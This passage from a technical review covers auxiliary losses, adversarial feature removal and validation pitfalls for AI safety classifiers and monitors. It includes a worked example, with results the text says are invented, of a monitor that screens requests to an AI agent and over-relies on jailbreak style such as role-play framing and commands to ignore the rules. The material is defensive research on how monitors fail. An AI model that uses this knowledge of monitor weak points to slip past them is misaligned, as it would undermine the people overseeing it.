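| MT-CRL without the third penalty | +5.9% | +0.2% | +3.2% | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.0% |
| MT-CRL | +8.1% | +1.1% | +7.1% | +2.8% | +8.2% | +5.5% |

Two methods that adjust conflicting gradients each gained 3.5% on average, so simpler methods may achieve a good part of MT-CRL's gain. Ordinary multitask training did better than single-task training on three of the five datasets. Sharing an encoder may have added shortcuts there too, but its benefits outweighed any harm from them.

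In MovieLens, for example, each task concerns one film genre, and the inputs include the words in a film's title. For children's films, the ordinary model relied on a module whose most important words included "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues suspect this happened because of the word "club", which appears in the titles of some children's films and alongside "strip" and "die" in those of crime and war films. After they added MT-CRL, the module for children's films responded to words such as "Alice" and "Jungle".

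The third penalty needs labelled data with a different correlation. Hu and colleagues used their validation sets for this, and gave the rival methods the same data as extra training examples to keep the comparison fair. A developer worried about refusals would need labelled conversations in which an assistant answered harmful requests. Adding those conversations to the main training data would be simpler, but Hu and colleagues' experiments don't show which approach would work better for a safety classifier.

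Another option is to give the shortcut its own part of the network. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) does this for reward models that judge text and images together but can score well in training from the text alone. It adds a branch that models this shortcut during training, then removes the branch before the model is used. The resulting models lost less accuracy than standard ones on data where text-only features failed.

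### Reversing the gradient

If a developer can label an unwanted feature, a more direct approach is to train the encoder to discard it. A nuisance feature is one that the verdict should not depend on, such as the writer's dialect. A small head called the adversary learns to predict this feature from the encoder's output by minimising its own loss, L_nuisance. Meanwhile, the encoder and main head minimise

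L_main − λ · L_nuisance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe the usual way to train an encoder against an adversary. A gradient reversal layer between the two passes the encoder's output to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradient that returns to the encoder by −λ. The adversary learns to detect the nuisance feature, and the reversed gradient trains the encoder to make that detection harder.

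The adversary must still be trained to predict correctly. If it were also trained to raise its loss, it could give the wrong answer every time, and the encoder would not have to discard anything.

Suppose the adversary assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct dialect, so L_nuisance is 0.11. If the encoder stops representing dialect, the adversary performs at chance and L_nuisance rises to 0.69. With λ = 1, this change lowers the encoder's total loss as long as it raises L_main by less than about 0.6. An increase of 0.6 is large, because a classifier that has learned nothing about a balanced yes-or-no label has a main loss of only 0.69.

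The method can also fail to change the encoder when change is most needed. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) notes that the gradient vanishes when the adversary can easily tell two data sources apart. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the adversary's output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the adversary gives to the correct answer. The size is 0.5 when the adversary is guessing, but 0.01 when it gives the correct answer a probability of 99%.

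*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which develops a defence against jailbreaks and backdoors in language models, found that gradient reversal worked less well than alternating between training a classifier and training the model against it. The paper suggests that the classifier and the model need large gradients at opposite times.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) also alternates between training the adversary and training the encoder, but it trains the encoder to make the adversary output 0.5 rather than to raise the adversary's loss. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the adversary's output has size |p − 0.5|, which is 0.49 when the adversary assigns 99% probability to one class and zero when it assigns 50% to each.

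### Dialect, identity terms, data source and style

Dialect is a well-documented shortcut in hate-speech detection. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) more often than tweets in Standard American English. Xia and colleagues tried to remove dialect information from the encoder. No dataset had labels for both toxicity and dialect, so they used an existing model to infer each tweet's dialect.

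They trained classifiers on two toxicity datasets and measured how often each one labeled harmless AAE tweets offensive. They also tested the classifiers on a separate set of 20,000 AAE tweets, which they assumed were all harmless.

| Training data | Test tweets in AAE | False alarms without adversary | False alarms with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | Same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
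| 100,000 tweets | Separate collection | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 25,000 tweets | Same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 25,000 tweets | Separate collection | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With the larger training set, the adversary reduced false alarms and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.9 points. With the smaller one, false alarms rose slightly. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the smaller test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. In the larger dataset's test set, the figure was 71%. Having so few harmless tweets makes the third row unreliable, but it can't explain the lack of improvement on the separate collection. The smaller training set may have had the same imbalance, which would have left the classifier few examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

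The encoders also kept much of the dialect information. The adversary's accuracy fell by only about 6 to 10 points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other, although Xia and colleagues gave the adversarial loss 19 times the weight of the main loss. After six to eight epochs of adversarial training, accuracy on hate speech dropped sharply.

Identity terms, such as the names of religions and ethnic groups, are another common nuisance because, as *SS-BERT* (2021) notes, they appear more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Some researchers train the model to predict identity as an ordinary auxiliary task, rather than penalizing it for doing so. According to Xia and colleagues' summary of *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), this helps the model focus on the parts of a comment that are actually toxic.

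Both approaches can make sense. Suppose an encoder's measure of hostility reads two points too high whenever a comment mentions Muslims. If the encoder represents the mention separately, the main head can subtract the two points. The training labels determine whether it does this or instead adds weight to the mention, as in the refusal example. Identity prediction is therefore most likely to help when the dataset includes many harmless comments that mention the same groups.

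When a classifier trains on several datasets, the nuisance variable can be the dataset each text came from. *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (2022) uses a source classifier to find terms specific to one dataset, then penalises the hate-speech classifier for relying on them. This consistently improved performance on the target dataset. The penalty is more selective than gradient reversal, which tries to remove all information about the source.

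A developer could also treat jailbreak style as a nuisance, although no published safety classifier seems to use gradient reversal to remove it. PerceptGuard's attack-type loss does the opposite by training the encoder to represent how a request is disguised.

Style and harm can be almost inseparable in real data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish safety classifier on 520 prompts, most written as jailbreak-style commands and 97% labeled "crime". When they used these prompts to set the classifier's thresholds, it flagged every safe input as crime. The thresholds caused this error, not the encoder, but an adversary trained on such data would have the same shortage of harmless examples.

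### The cost of removing too much

Suppose a dataset has 100 jailbreak-styled requests, 90 of them harmful, and 100 plain requests, 10 of them harmful. If the encoder's output contains no information about style, it has the same distribution for both groups. Any classifier that uses only this output must therefore flag both groups at the same rate. The table shows the fewest errors such a classifier could make at three flagging rates.

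| Requests flagged in each group | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0 | 40% |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| 90 | 0 | 80 | 40% |

If the classifier flags the same share r of each group, it misclassifies at least |0.9 − r| of the jailbreak-styled requests and |r − 0.1| of the plain ones. These add up to at least 0.8, so the average error rate is at least 40%. A classifier that used style alone would misclassify only 10% of this dataset.

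If instead half the requests in each style are harmful, a classifier that uses only style does no better than guessing, while one that flags both styles at the same rate could be perfect. Removing style information lowers accuracy because style and harm are correlated in the training data. A developer with enough examples can avoid this drop by first balancing the styles within each label.

Another solution is to require equal flagging rates across the two styles only among harmful requests and, separately, among harmless ones. A perfect classifier meets this requirement, because it flags all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones in either style. Fairness researchers call this requirement equality of odds, and the stricter requirement of equal overall rates demographic parity. To train for equality of odds, a developer can use one adversary for harmful requests and another for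 harmless ones. The adversaries then don't push the encoder to discard style information that follows from the harm label.

This version needs harmless jailbreak-styled requests and harmful plain ones, and the example has only ten of each. It also depends on the labels being right. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that annotators overestimate the toxicity of AAE. A classifier that reproduced those mistaken labels perfectly would satisfy equality of odds when measured against them, but still treat harmless AAE as toxic.

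### Information that survives removal

A text encoder's output may still contain a feature that an adversary fails to detect. Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets to predict either their sentiment or whether they mentioned another user. In each experiment, they also trained an adversary to predict the race (inferred partly from dialect), gender or age of the tweet's author. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time and the main label would not predict that attribute.

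During training, the adversary's accuracy settled at about 50%, which suggested that the encoder had discarded the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design, called the attacker, to recover the attribute. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Main task, hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, adversarial training | Main task, no adversarial training | Main task, adversarial training |
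|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but the attacker's accuracy stayed above chance in every case. Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but training on the main task failed with ten. Raising λ to 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%.

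Another experiment correlated race with sentiment by drawing 80% of the tweets with one sentiment from one group and 80% of those with the other sentiment from the other group. After adversarial training, the attacker was 60.6% accurate. Making the adversary larger raised the attacker's accuracy to between 63.8% and 69.4%. This case is more relevant to safety classifiers because their nuisance features are usually correlated with harm.

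Elazar later joined Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and others in writing a reply, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the gender and age experiments with a test set of tweets by new authors. After adversarial training, the attacker was 53.7% accurate on gender and 53.5% on age. On tweets and other texts from different collections, its accuracy was mostly close to 50%. They conclude that the attacker had learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions elsewhere.

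However, the attacker also did little better than chance on most of the other collections when the encoder had no adversarial training. Those encoders may therefore have contained little general information about gender or age to remove. Barrett and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on race, where the attacker had done best. They say their results don't show whether adversarial training is a good method. They argue that an attacker needs testing on new sources, just as a safety classifier does.

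The main head may ignore information that an attacker can recover anywhere, so that information may have no effect on the verdict. Wrongly ruling out a shortcut is more dangerous than wrongly suspecting one. If an adversary is at 50% accuracy, a developer may believe that the classifier can't be using dialect when it still is.

### Damage to core features

Removing a nuisance feature can also destroy the features that the verdict needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, attribute this to the predictor of the nuisance feature, which can rely on the core feature. They prove that the predictor can do this even when the nuisance feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

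Their first target is null-space projection, which trains a linear predictor of the nuisance feature, removes from the representation the direction that predictor uses, and repeats until no linear predictor can recover the feature. Unlike gradient reversal, it can be used with probes on frozen activations.

For example, suppose each request has a style value, positive for jailbreak style and negative for plain, and a harm value of 1 or −1. The training data contains the first four kinds of request in the table. A predictor that used only the style value would identify every style correctly, with a smallest margin of 1. Weighting style and harm equally raises that margin to 1.41, so a method that maximises the margin would use equal weights. Removing the equal-weight direction subtracts the average of a request's style and harm values from each of them.

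| Request | Style and harm before | Style and harm after |
|---|---|---|
| Mild jailbreak style, harmful | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fairly plain, harmless | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Strong jailbreak style, harmless | 3, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Very plain, harmful | −3, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Strong jailbreak style, harmful (new) | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |

The first two kinds of request are now identical, although only one is harmful. A classifier that had correctly relied only on the harm value would now classify the new request as harmless, because the request's harm value has changed from 1 to −1. The classifier now depends on style, which it ignored before the projection.

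Kumar and colleagues found similar damage in practice. They trained classifiers on examples where the nuisance feature never varied, so the classifiers didn't use it. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the nuisance was the presence of words such as "never". Repeated projection reduced this classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tested except zero. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%.

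Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. One test used an artificial dataset where the main and nuisance labels agreed 80% of the time. When the classifier's accuracy first dropped, changing the nuisance feature moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

Adversarial training did less damage but was also unreliable. It reduced the contradiction classifier's reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and brought no significant reduction on three other datasets. After adversarial training, a contradiction classifier that had not relied on negation started to do so.

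Developers can't detect this failure from the adversary's accuracy when the labels are correlated. In the dataset with 90 harmful jailbreak-styled requests and 10 harmful plain ones, an encoder that represented only harm would let an adversary guess the style correctly 90% of the time. An encoder that also represented some style information might give the adversary the same accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that such an encoder can exist and have a lower total loss than the harm-only encoder the developer wants.

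The theorems assume fixed features that are already separate from one another, and a loss that maximises the margin, but the experiments don't. Ravfogel, who helped introduce null-space projection, responded in a comment on *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, accepting that such constructions exist but saying that the methods work in practice and that researchers can test how robust the removed directions are. The disagreement may partly be about data, because removal is much safer when the nuisance and main labels are nearly independent than when one predicts the other.

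*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) observes that earlier attempts to keep more useful information let linear classifiers recover some of the unwanted concept. It looks for a way to keep that information while preventing any linear classifier from recovering the concept. This guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, such as a safety classifier with a hidden layer.

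*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) addresses those by projecting the representation onto fewer dimensions. Removing more dimensions makes the concept steadily harder to recover, but may also remove information about the main task.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) checks whether a method has removed a shortcut by testing the classifier on data where the original correlation between the shortcut and the label is preserved, absent or reversed. The reversed set is the most informative, because a classifier that relies on the shortcut does very badly on it.

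Kumar and colleagues suggest avoiding nuisance predictors where possible and instead using an agreement loss on pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance feature. One such pair is the printer request and the same request rewritten as a role-play script. The loss can only discourage reliance on styles that appear in the rewritten requests, so a classifier trained on role-play scripts might still fail on a request hidden in computer code.

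## Choosing auxiliary objectives, weights and tests

A developer with ten candidate auxiliary tasks has 1,024 possible combinations, and each combination also needs weights. Training a classifier for every option would take too much compute, so researchers have tried to automate the choice. Most of their methods score a task by how much it helps on data like the training data, where a shortcut looks as useful as the core feature.

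### Adjusting the auxiliary gradient

Du and colleagues decide at every training step how much of the auxiliary gradient to use. With main gradient g, auxiliary gradient a and learning rate η, their rule changes the shared parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ − η · [g + a · max(0, cos(g, a))]

One method weights the auxiliary gradient by its cosine similarity with the main gradient and ignores it when the similarity is negative. With small enough steps, training still reaches a local minimum of the main loss, though not necessarily faster than it would without the auxiliary loss. Similarity estimates from small batches are noisy, so most of the experiments used a simpler version that adds the whole auxiliary gradient unless the similarity is negative.

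They tested this rule on an image network trained to recognise one kind of object, with recognising another kind as the auxiliary task. With similar classes, such as huskies and malamutes, the rule sped up early learning but made little difference to final accuracy. With dissimilar classes, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, ordinary joint training did worse than training on the main task alone. The rule eventually recovered the lost performance, but it started blocking the harmful task only after about 15,000 steps.

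Dropping the whole auxiliary gradient also discards any part of it that would have helped. Dery, Dauphin and Grangier (2021), in *Auxiliary Task Update Decomposition*, divide it into three parts. They calculate the main gradient separately for individual examples, and find the directions that these gradients span. Any part of the auxiliary gradient outside those directions is neutral, because a small step along it leaves the main loss unchanged. Along each remaining direction, the auxiliary gradient is helpful if it has the same sign as the average main gradient and harmful if it has the opposite sign. The method then uses

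ã = w₊ · a₊ + w₋ · a₋ + w₀ · a₀

where a₊, a₋ and a₀ are the helpful, harmful and neutral parts, and the developer sets the three weights.

Suppose g = (2, 1, 0), a = (1, −3, 4), and the main examples' gradients vary only in the first two coordinates. The helpful part of a is (1, 0, 0), the harmful part is (0, −3, 0) and the neutral part is (0, 0, 4). The dot product of g and a is −1, so Du's rule would drop a. Setting w₋ to zero and the other weights to one leaves (1, 0, 4), whose dot product with g is 2. Dery and colleagues prove that when w₋ = 0 and the other weights aren't negative, a small enough step on the full dataset increases neither loss. They report that their method outperforms widely used baselines on text and image classification.

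However, the neutral part is neutral only for the training loss. In the earlier gradient example, where the aim and the word "counterfeit" always coincided, the most useful auxiliary task was entirely neutral, so setting w₀ to zero would delete it. Keeping w₀ at one would preserve it, but would also preserve a task that made the classifier rely more on the word and less on the aim.

Other methods learn the weights. *Adaptive Transfer Learning on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trains a small model to set each task's weight from its gradient similarity, its current loss and its type. Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025), in *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a well-known alternative that gives each task a learned noise level σ and adds up L / (2σ²) + ln σ over the tasks. For a given loss L, the best value of σ² is L, so the task's weight is 1 / (2L). Relative to the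 main task, this amounts to

λ = L_main / L_aux

If the main loss is 0.2 and the auxiliary loss is 0.05, λ is 4. The formula gives easier tasks more weight, whether or not they help. For example, a label that the network can predict from a few stock jailbreak phrases would get a large weight.

### Grouping tasks and generating new ones

Task-grouping methods try to predict which tasks will help each other without training every combination. In *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, Ayman and Mukhopadhyay (2026) base their initial predictions on how similar the tasks' updates to the shared parameters are, then train a limited number of groups and use the results to improve the predictions. For language models, *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) uses gradients calculated on the original model to estimate the result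 of fine-tuning on a set of tasks. It repeats this for many random sets, and each estimate takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

Developers can't safely reuse such predictions in a different setting. According to *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026), an earlier study of image tasks found that whether two tasks helped each other depended on the size of the network and the amount of data. It also found no link between how much tasks helped each other when trained together and how much they helped when trained one after the other (correlations between −0.24 and −0.12). A task that works well for pretraining may therefore be a poor auxiliary objective, and a pilot with a small classifier may lead developers to choose the wrong task for a large one.

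Goldfeder and colleagues generate the auxiliary labels themselves. A second network assigns a label to each training image, the main network trains on both labels, and the second network receives a reward when the main loss is low on another batch. Part of the reward encourages it to use many different labels, because one auxiliary label per main class would add no information. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 20 broad classes:

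| Auxiliary labels | Accuracy on the 20 classes |
|---|---|
| None | 71.9% |
| Human labels for 100 narrower classes | 75.5% |
| Generated by an earlier method that differentiates through training | 76.0% |
| Generated by reinforcement learning | 76.2% |

Generated labels did at least as well as human ones, which could save a lot of annotation. But the batch that determines the reward comes from the training set. If every harmful training request contained "counterfeit", labels that helped the classifier find that word would get as much reward as labels that helped it recognise the request's aim. A developer could calculate the reward on unfamiliar kinds of harm instead, but would then need separate unfamiliar data for testing.

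### Fixed sums as a baseline

Two studies in 2022 questioned whether elaborate methods for combining losses are worth using. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with a plain sum of the losses, and let every method use ordinary techniques against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. None of the elaborate methods consistently beat the plain sum across image tasks and simulated robot control. On a benchmark with 40 tasks, PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient, took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data.

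Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly by reducing overfitting. When they removed the ordinary safeguards against overfitting, the special methods delayed it much as a penalty on large weights did.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the fixed weights instead of keeping them equal. They trained models to translate English into two languages and plotted performance on one against performance on the other. In every pair with plentiful data, the special multi-task optimization methods produced results on the same curve as fixed weights. When one language had far less data, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 beat all the special methods on test data.

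Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have found gains that were not there. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The choice of those rates changed the best result 6 to 7 times as much as the random seed did, so repeating an experiment with several seeds doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline. Calculating separate gradients also slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A larger model was a better use of the extra computation, since one with four times as many layers ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved both translations.

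Gama and Grassi (2025) partly defend the special methods in a later reply, *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*. They argue that the earlier benchmarks were too easy, and they tested harder ones. The table shows the average relative change in performance compared with training a separate model for each task.

| Problem | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
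| Overlapping digits, two tasks | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Properties of molecules, 11 tasks | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did much worse than the special methods, but well-chosen fixed weights nearly matched them. Gama and Grassi obtained those weights by running a special method first and averaging the weights it converged to, so finding them took extra compute. On the molecules, another set of weights obtained this way gave results from about −50% to −95%. *AutoScale* (2025) also describes the compute needed to find good fixed weights as a major open problem, and proposes a way to find them within one training run.

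*Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from using multi-objective methods on single tasks with several losses. The methods raised the share of generated molecules that met all three targets from 23.5% to 54.1%. But in image classification, most of the gain came from balancing the classes and using a fixed sum of the losses. One method improved an image model with five losses but worsened the version with three. The multi-objective methods added 2% to 64% to training time.

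The same study explains why conflicting gradients may do no harm. A small step on the fixed sum raises the main loss only if

g · (g + λa) = |g|² + λ (g · a) < 0

If the main and auxiliary gradients are equally long and have a cosine of −0.5, the combined step raises the main loss only when the auxiliary weight λ exceeds 2. At λ = 0.3, the step lowers the main loss until the main gradient shrinks to 15% of the auxiliary gradient's length, which may happen late in training.

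None of these comparisons used a safety classifier, and Gama and Grassi exclude problems where only one task matters. But the case for a fixed sum should be stronger for such problems, because with one auxiliary objective a developer has only one weight to choose and can try several values. It is harder to find data for judging which value is best.

### Why ordinary validation misleads

Ordinary validation data comes from the same sources as the training data, so testing on it misses any benefit that appears only on data from other sources. Bisht and Agarwal (2026) give an example from chemistry in *Physics-Aware Auxiliary Losses Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization of a GNN Synthesizability Filter*. They trained a network to predict whether a molecule is easy to make. One auxiliary loss trained it to predict the molecule's structural complexity, and the other penalised it for confidently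 predicting that a physically strained molecule was easy to make. For the out-of-distribution test, they trained the network on drug-like molecules and tested it on natural products.

| Auxiliary losses | AUROC, familiar molecules | AUROC, natural products (mean of five runs) | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9963 | 0.9774 | |
| Complexity | 0.9948 | 0.9834 | +0.0060 |
| Strain | 0.9956 | 0.9805 | +0.0032 |
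| Both | 0.9965 | 0.9840 | +0.0066 |

The four versions differ by less than 0.002 on familiar molecules. A developer who looked only at that column would probably have rejected the complexity loss, which scores lowest there but nearly the highest on natural products.

The OOD gains are small, although the largest removes 29% of the remaining error (1 − AUROC). Using both losses helped in all five runs. Each loss alone helped in four of five, but a loss with no effect would do at least that well about 19% of the time. Bisht and Agarwal's intervals all exclude zero, but they come from resampling only five differences. A standard t-interval for the strain loss would include zero, running from about −0.0003 to 0.0066.

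Their first attempt shows the risk of relying on one run. The strain loss appeared to reduce OOD AUROC by 0.0125, and only the combination appeared to help. The code had fixed the random data split but not the network's starting weights. After they fixed both and ran five seeds, the pattern disappeared.

The chemistry task may also have been unusually favourable to auxiliary losses. Its main labels come from a formula that combines the rarity of a molecule's fragments with a penalty for complexity, so the complexity loss trains the model on something close to part of the label's definition. No formula defines harm, and a safety developer will rarely find an auxiliary target so closely tied to the main label.

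Validation scores can favour the worse classifier. Górski and colleagues made two standard changes to their Polish safety classifier, keeping everything else the same. They gave more weight to rare categories of harm, and they based the verdict on the average of all the token representations instead of a single summary token. The F1 scores below are averages over five categories.

| Version | Validation F1 | OOD F1 |
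|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9111 | 0.699 |
| More weight on rare categories | 0.9136 | 0.656 |
| Averaged tokens | 0.9138 | 0.606 |

The two rankings are exactly opposite. Neither change is an auxiliary objective, but a developer choosing λ by validation F1 would face the same risk.

The OOD differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for the original version's score of 0.699 is 0.493 to 0.797, largely because one of the five categories has only four positive examples. Górski and colleagues also used this benchmark to select the original version, which gives it an unfair advantage over later variants. Four other benchmarks provide a better check. Giving more weight to rare categories lowered F1 from 0.644 to 0.613 on one and from 0.562 to 0.511 on another, made almost no difference on a third, and raised it from 0.671 to 0.687 on the fourth. These results show that a validation gain of 0.0025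 is no reason to expect an OOD gain.

### A worked selection for jailbreak style

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a monitor to screen requests to an AI agent, and suspects that it relies on jailbreak style, such as role-play framing or commands to ignore the rules. The results for this monitor are invented.

**Confirming the shortcut.** The developer needs to test the monitor on harmful and harmless requests in both plain and jailbreak style. Górski and colleagues used a similar benchmark, with 810 prompts inside a role-play or fictional frame and 915 plain ones. Harmful prompts make up 42% of the first group and 45% of the second, so style barely predicts harm. The frame lowered their classifier's F1 from 0.570 to 0.551, a difference that could be chance, and lowered a competing classifier's from 0.512 to 0.425. The invented monitor flags 1% of plain harmless requests but 14% of harmless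 ones in jailbreak style, and it misses many plain harmful requests. If its errors had been similar in both styles, the developer would have had no reason to add an objective against this shortcut.

**The auxiliary signal should separate style from harm.** The developer can check this by measuring how well style alone predicts the auxiliary target. An attack-type label fails because it largely describes style. A harm-category label passes, but the monitor could learn it from topic words. The developer instead creates 1,000 groups of four requests. One group contains the printer request, its harmless counterpart about stage money, and a role-play version of each. Style doesn't predict harm within a group because each style appears in one harmful and one harmless request.

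All four requests get ordinary labels and enter the main loss. The auxiliary loss then compares the plain and role-play versions of the same request:

L = L_main + λ · average of (z_plain − z_role-play)²

Here z is the monitor's score before it becomes a probability. If the printer request scores 2.0 in role-play and −0.5 in plain form, the penalty is 6.25. People have to check a sample of the rewrites, because adding role-play can change what the user is requesting.

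**The development and test sets should use whole harm types and formats that are left out of training.** The developer trains on fraud, weapons and harassment, in direct questions and role-play scripts. Cyberattacks and requests written as computer code form a development set for choosing λ. Self-harm and requests hidden in e-mails form a final test set, which the developer uses only once. Each set must also include harmless requests in the same formats, and all four members of a group must stay in the same set.

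The developer also has to search for duplicates. Górski and colleagues found that 899 of the 900 examples in a public benchmark were already in their training data. They searched only for exact copies, so they could have missed near-copies.

**Sweeping λ over several seeds.** Published weights range from 0.3 for UniGuard's contrastive loss to 100 for HateXplain's attention loss, so a value from another project is of little use. Bisht and Agarwal chose weights that made the auxiliary term about 10% to 30% of the main loss. If the monitor's main loss is 0.20 and its average penalty is 1.0, that rule gives a λ between 0.02 and 0.06. The developer tries λ = 0 and values well above and below this range, tunes the learning rate separately for each, and then trains with five seeds per value.

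**The developer compares monitors at a fixed false-positive rate.** They set each trained monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless requests in the development set, then measure recall. Otherwise, a monitor could appear better simply because it flags more requests. Górski and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.700 on jailbreak-style prompts with thresholds that flagged every safe text, but 0.496 with thresholds that flagged only 5.5% of safe texts.

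| λ | AUROC, familiar data | Recall at 1% false positives, development set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 58% |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 59% |
| 0.03 | 0.985 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.984 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.981 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.966 | 47% |

Results on familiar data give no reason to use the auxiliary loss, but λ = 0.1 does best on the development set, with a 9-point gain. That gain is probably too optimistic because the developer picked the best of six values, so the final test set gives a fairer estimate. The test set needs plenty of harmless requests, since a 1% false-alarm rate on 2,000 of them is only 20 false alarms. The developer should also report how many test requests the monitor flags at the threshold chosen on the development set, because an operator can't reset the threshold for attacks that nobody has seen.

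### Controls

The final test has to show whether the auxiliary loss itself helped, and whether something simpler would have worked as well. The results below are invented and again show recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Classifier | Recall, final test |
|---|---|
| Original training data | 44% |
| Original data and the 1,000 groups, λ = 0 | 55% |
| Same data, λ = 0.1 | 61% |
| Same data, λ = 0.1, shuffled partners | 56% |
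| Original data and more ordinary labels at equal cost | 49% |
| Larger prompted model | 66% |

**The same data without the auxiliary loss.** Adding the new groups raises recall by 11 points even without the agreement loss. Comparing only the finished monitor with the original would make the whole 17-point gain look like an effect of the loss. In UniGuard, too, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the new data.

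The remaining gain is 6 points. If the gains for the five seeds are 9, 4, 7, 6 and 4, the 95% interval is about 3.4 to 8.6, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance differences between training runs. The interval doesn't measure whether the gain extends to other kinds of harm, so the developer should repeat the procedure with different types held out.

**Shuffled targets.** For an auxiliary label, the developer would shuffle the labels among examples with the same verdict. An agreement loss uses partners instead of labels, so here each request gets a partner with the same verdict and the same style. The loss still pulls their scores together, but it no longer compares requests in different styles. A fully random shuffle would pair harmful requests with harmless ones and make the verdicts less accurate, so the real loss would look better by comparison than it is. The shuffled version gains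 only 1 point, so most of the benefit depends on comparing the two styles.

**More main-task data with equal resources.** Writing and checking the groups took time that annotators could have spent labelling ordinary requests. The comparison should also match computation, since Xin and colleagues gained more from a larger model than from special methods. In this example, ordinary labels add only 5 points, probably because most of them repeat the correlation between style and harm. If they had matched the 61%, the developer could have avoided adding and tuning the extra loss.

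**A larger prompted model.** Hopkins and colleagues' results show how well a large model can perform with prompting alone. Here it beats every version of the trained monitor, so the monitor is worth keeping only if the larger model is too slow or expensive to run on every request. The developer could also use the larger model to review uncertain cases or label more training data.

A word-count classifier is easy to add to these controls. Górski and colleagues trained one that reached a validation F1 of 0.868, not far below their neural network's 0.911. On the OOD prompts, at thresholds suitable for deployment, the word-count classifier scored 0.462 and the neural network 0.496. When a word-count classifier does nearly as well as the monitor, the test may be too easy to show whether the monitor has learned anything about harm.

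### What developers report

Górski and colleagues at the company Billennium included an agreement loss called R-Drop in their training. It runs the same text through the network twice, with different random units switched off each time, and penalises differences between the predictions. They chose its weight, 0.20, in a search of 62 trials that also varied the learning rate and other settings. The search ranked the trials by validation F1, which later proved a poor guide to OOD performance.

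Removing R-Drop from the best configuration lowered OOD F1 by 2.0 points, a small drop given the benchmark's uncertainty. Removing all the synthetic training data, much of it written in the style of the OOD prompts, lowered OOD F1 by 16.2 points. A contrastive loss showed no OOD gain in early runs and was dropped without a controlled test.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained with an added text-prediction loss, and the generative Qwen3Guard is trained with added harm-category and refusal labels. The developers' papers don't include the most basic control, which is training without these additions. The developers may have run such tests privately.
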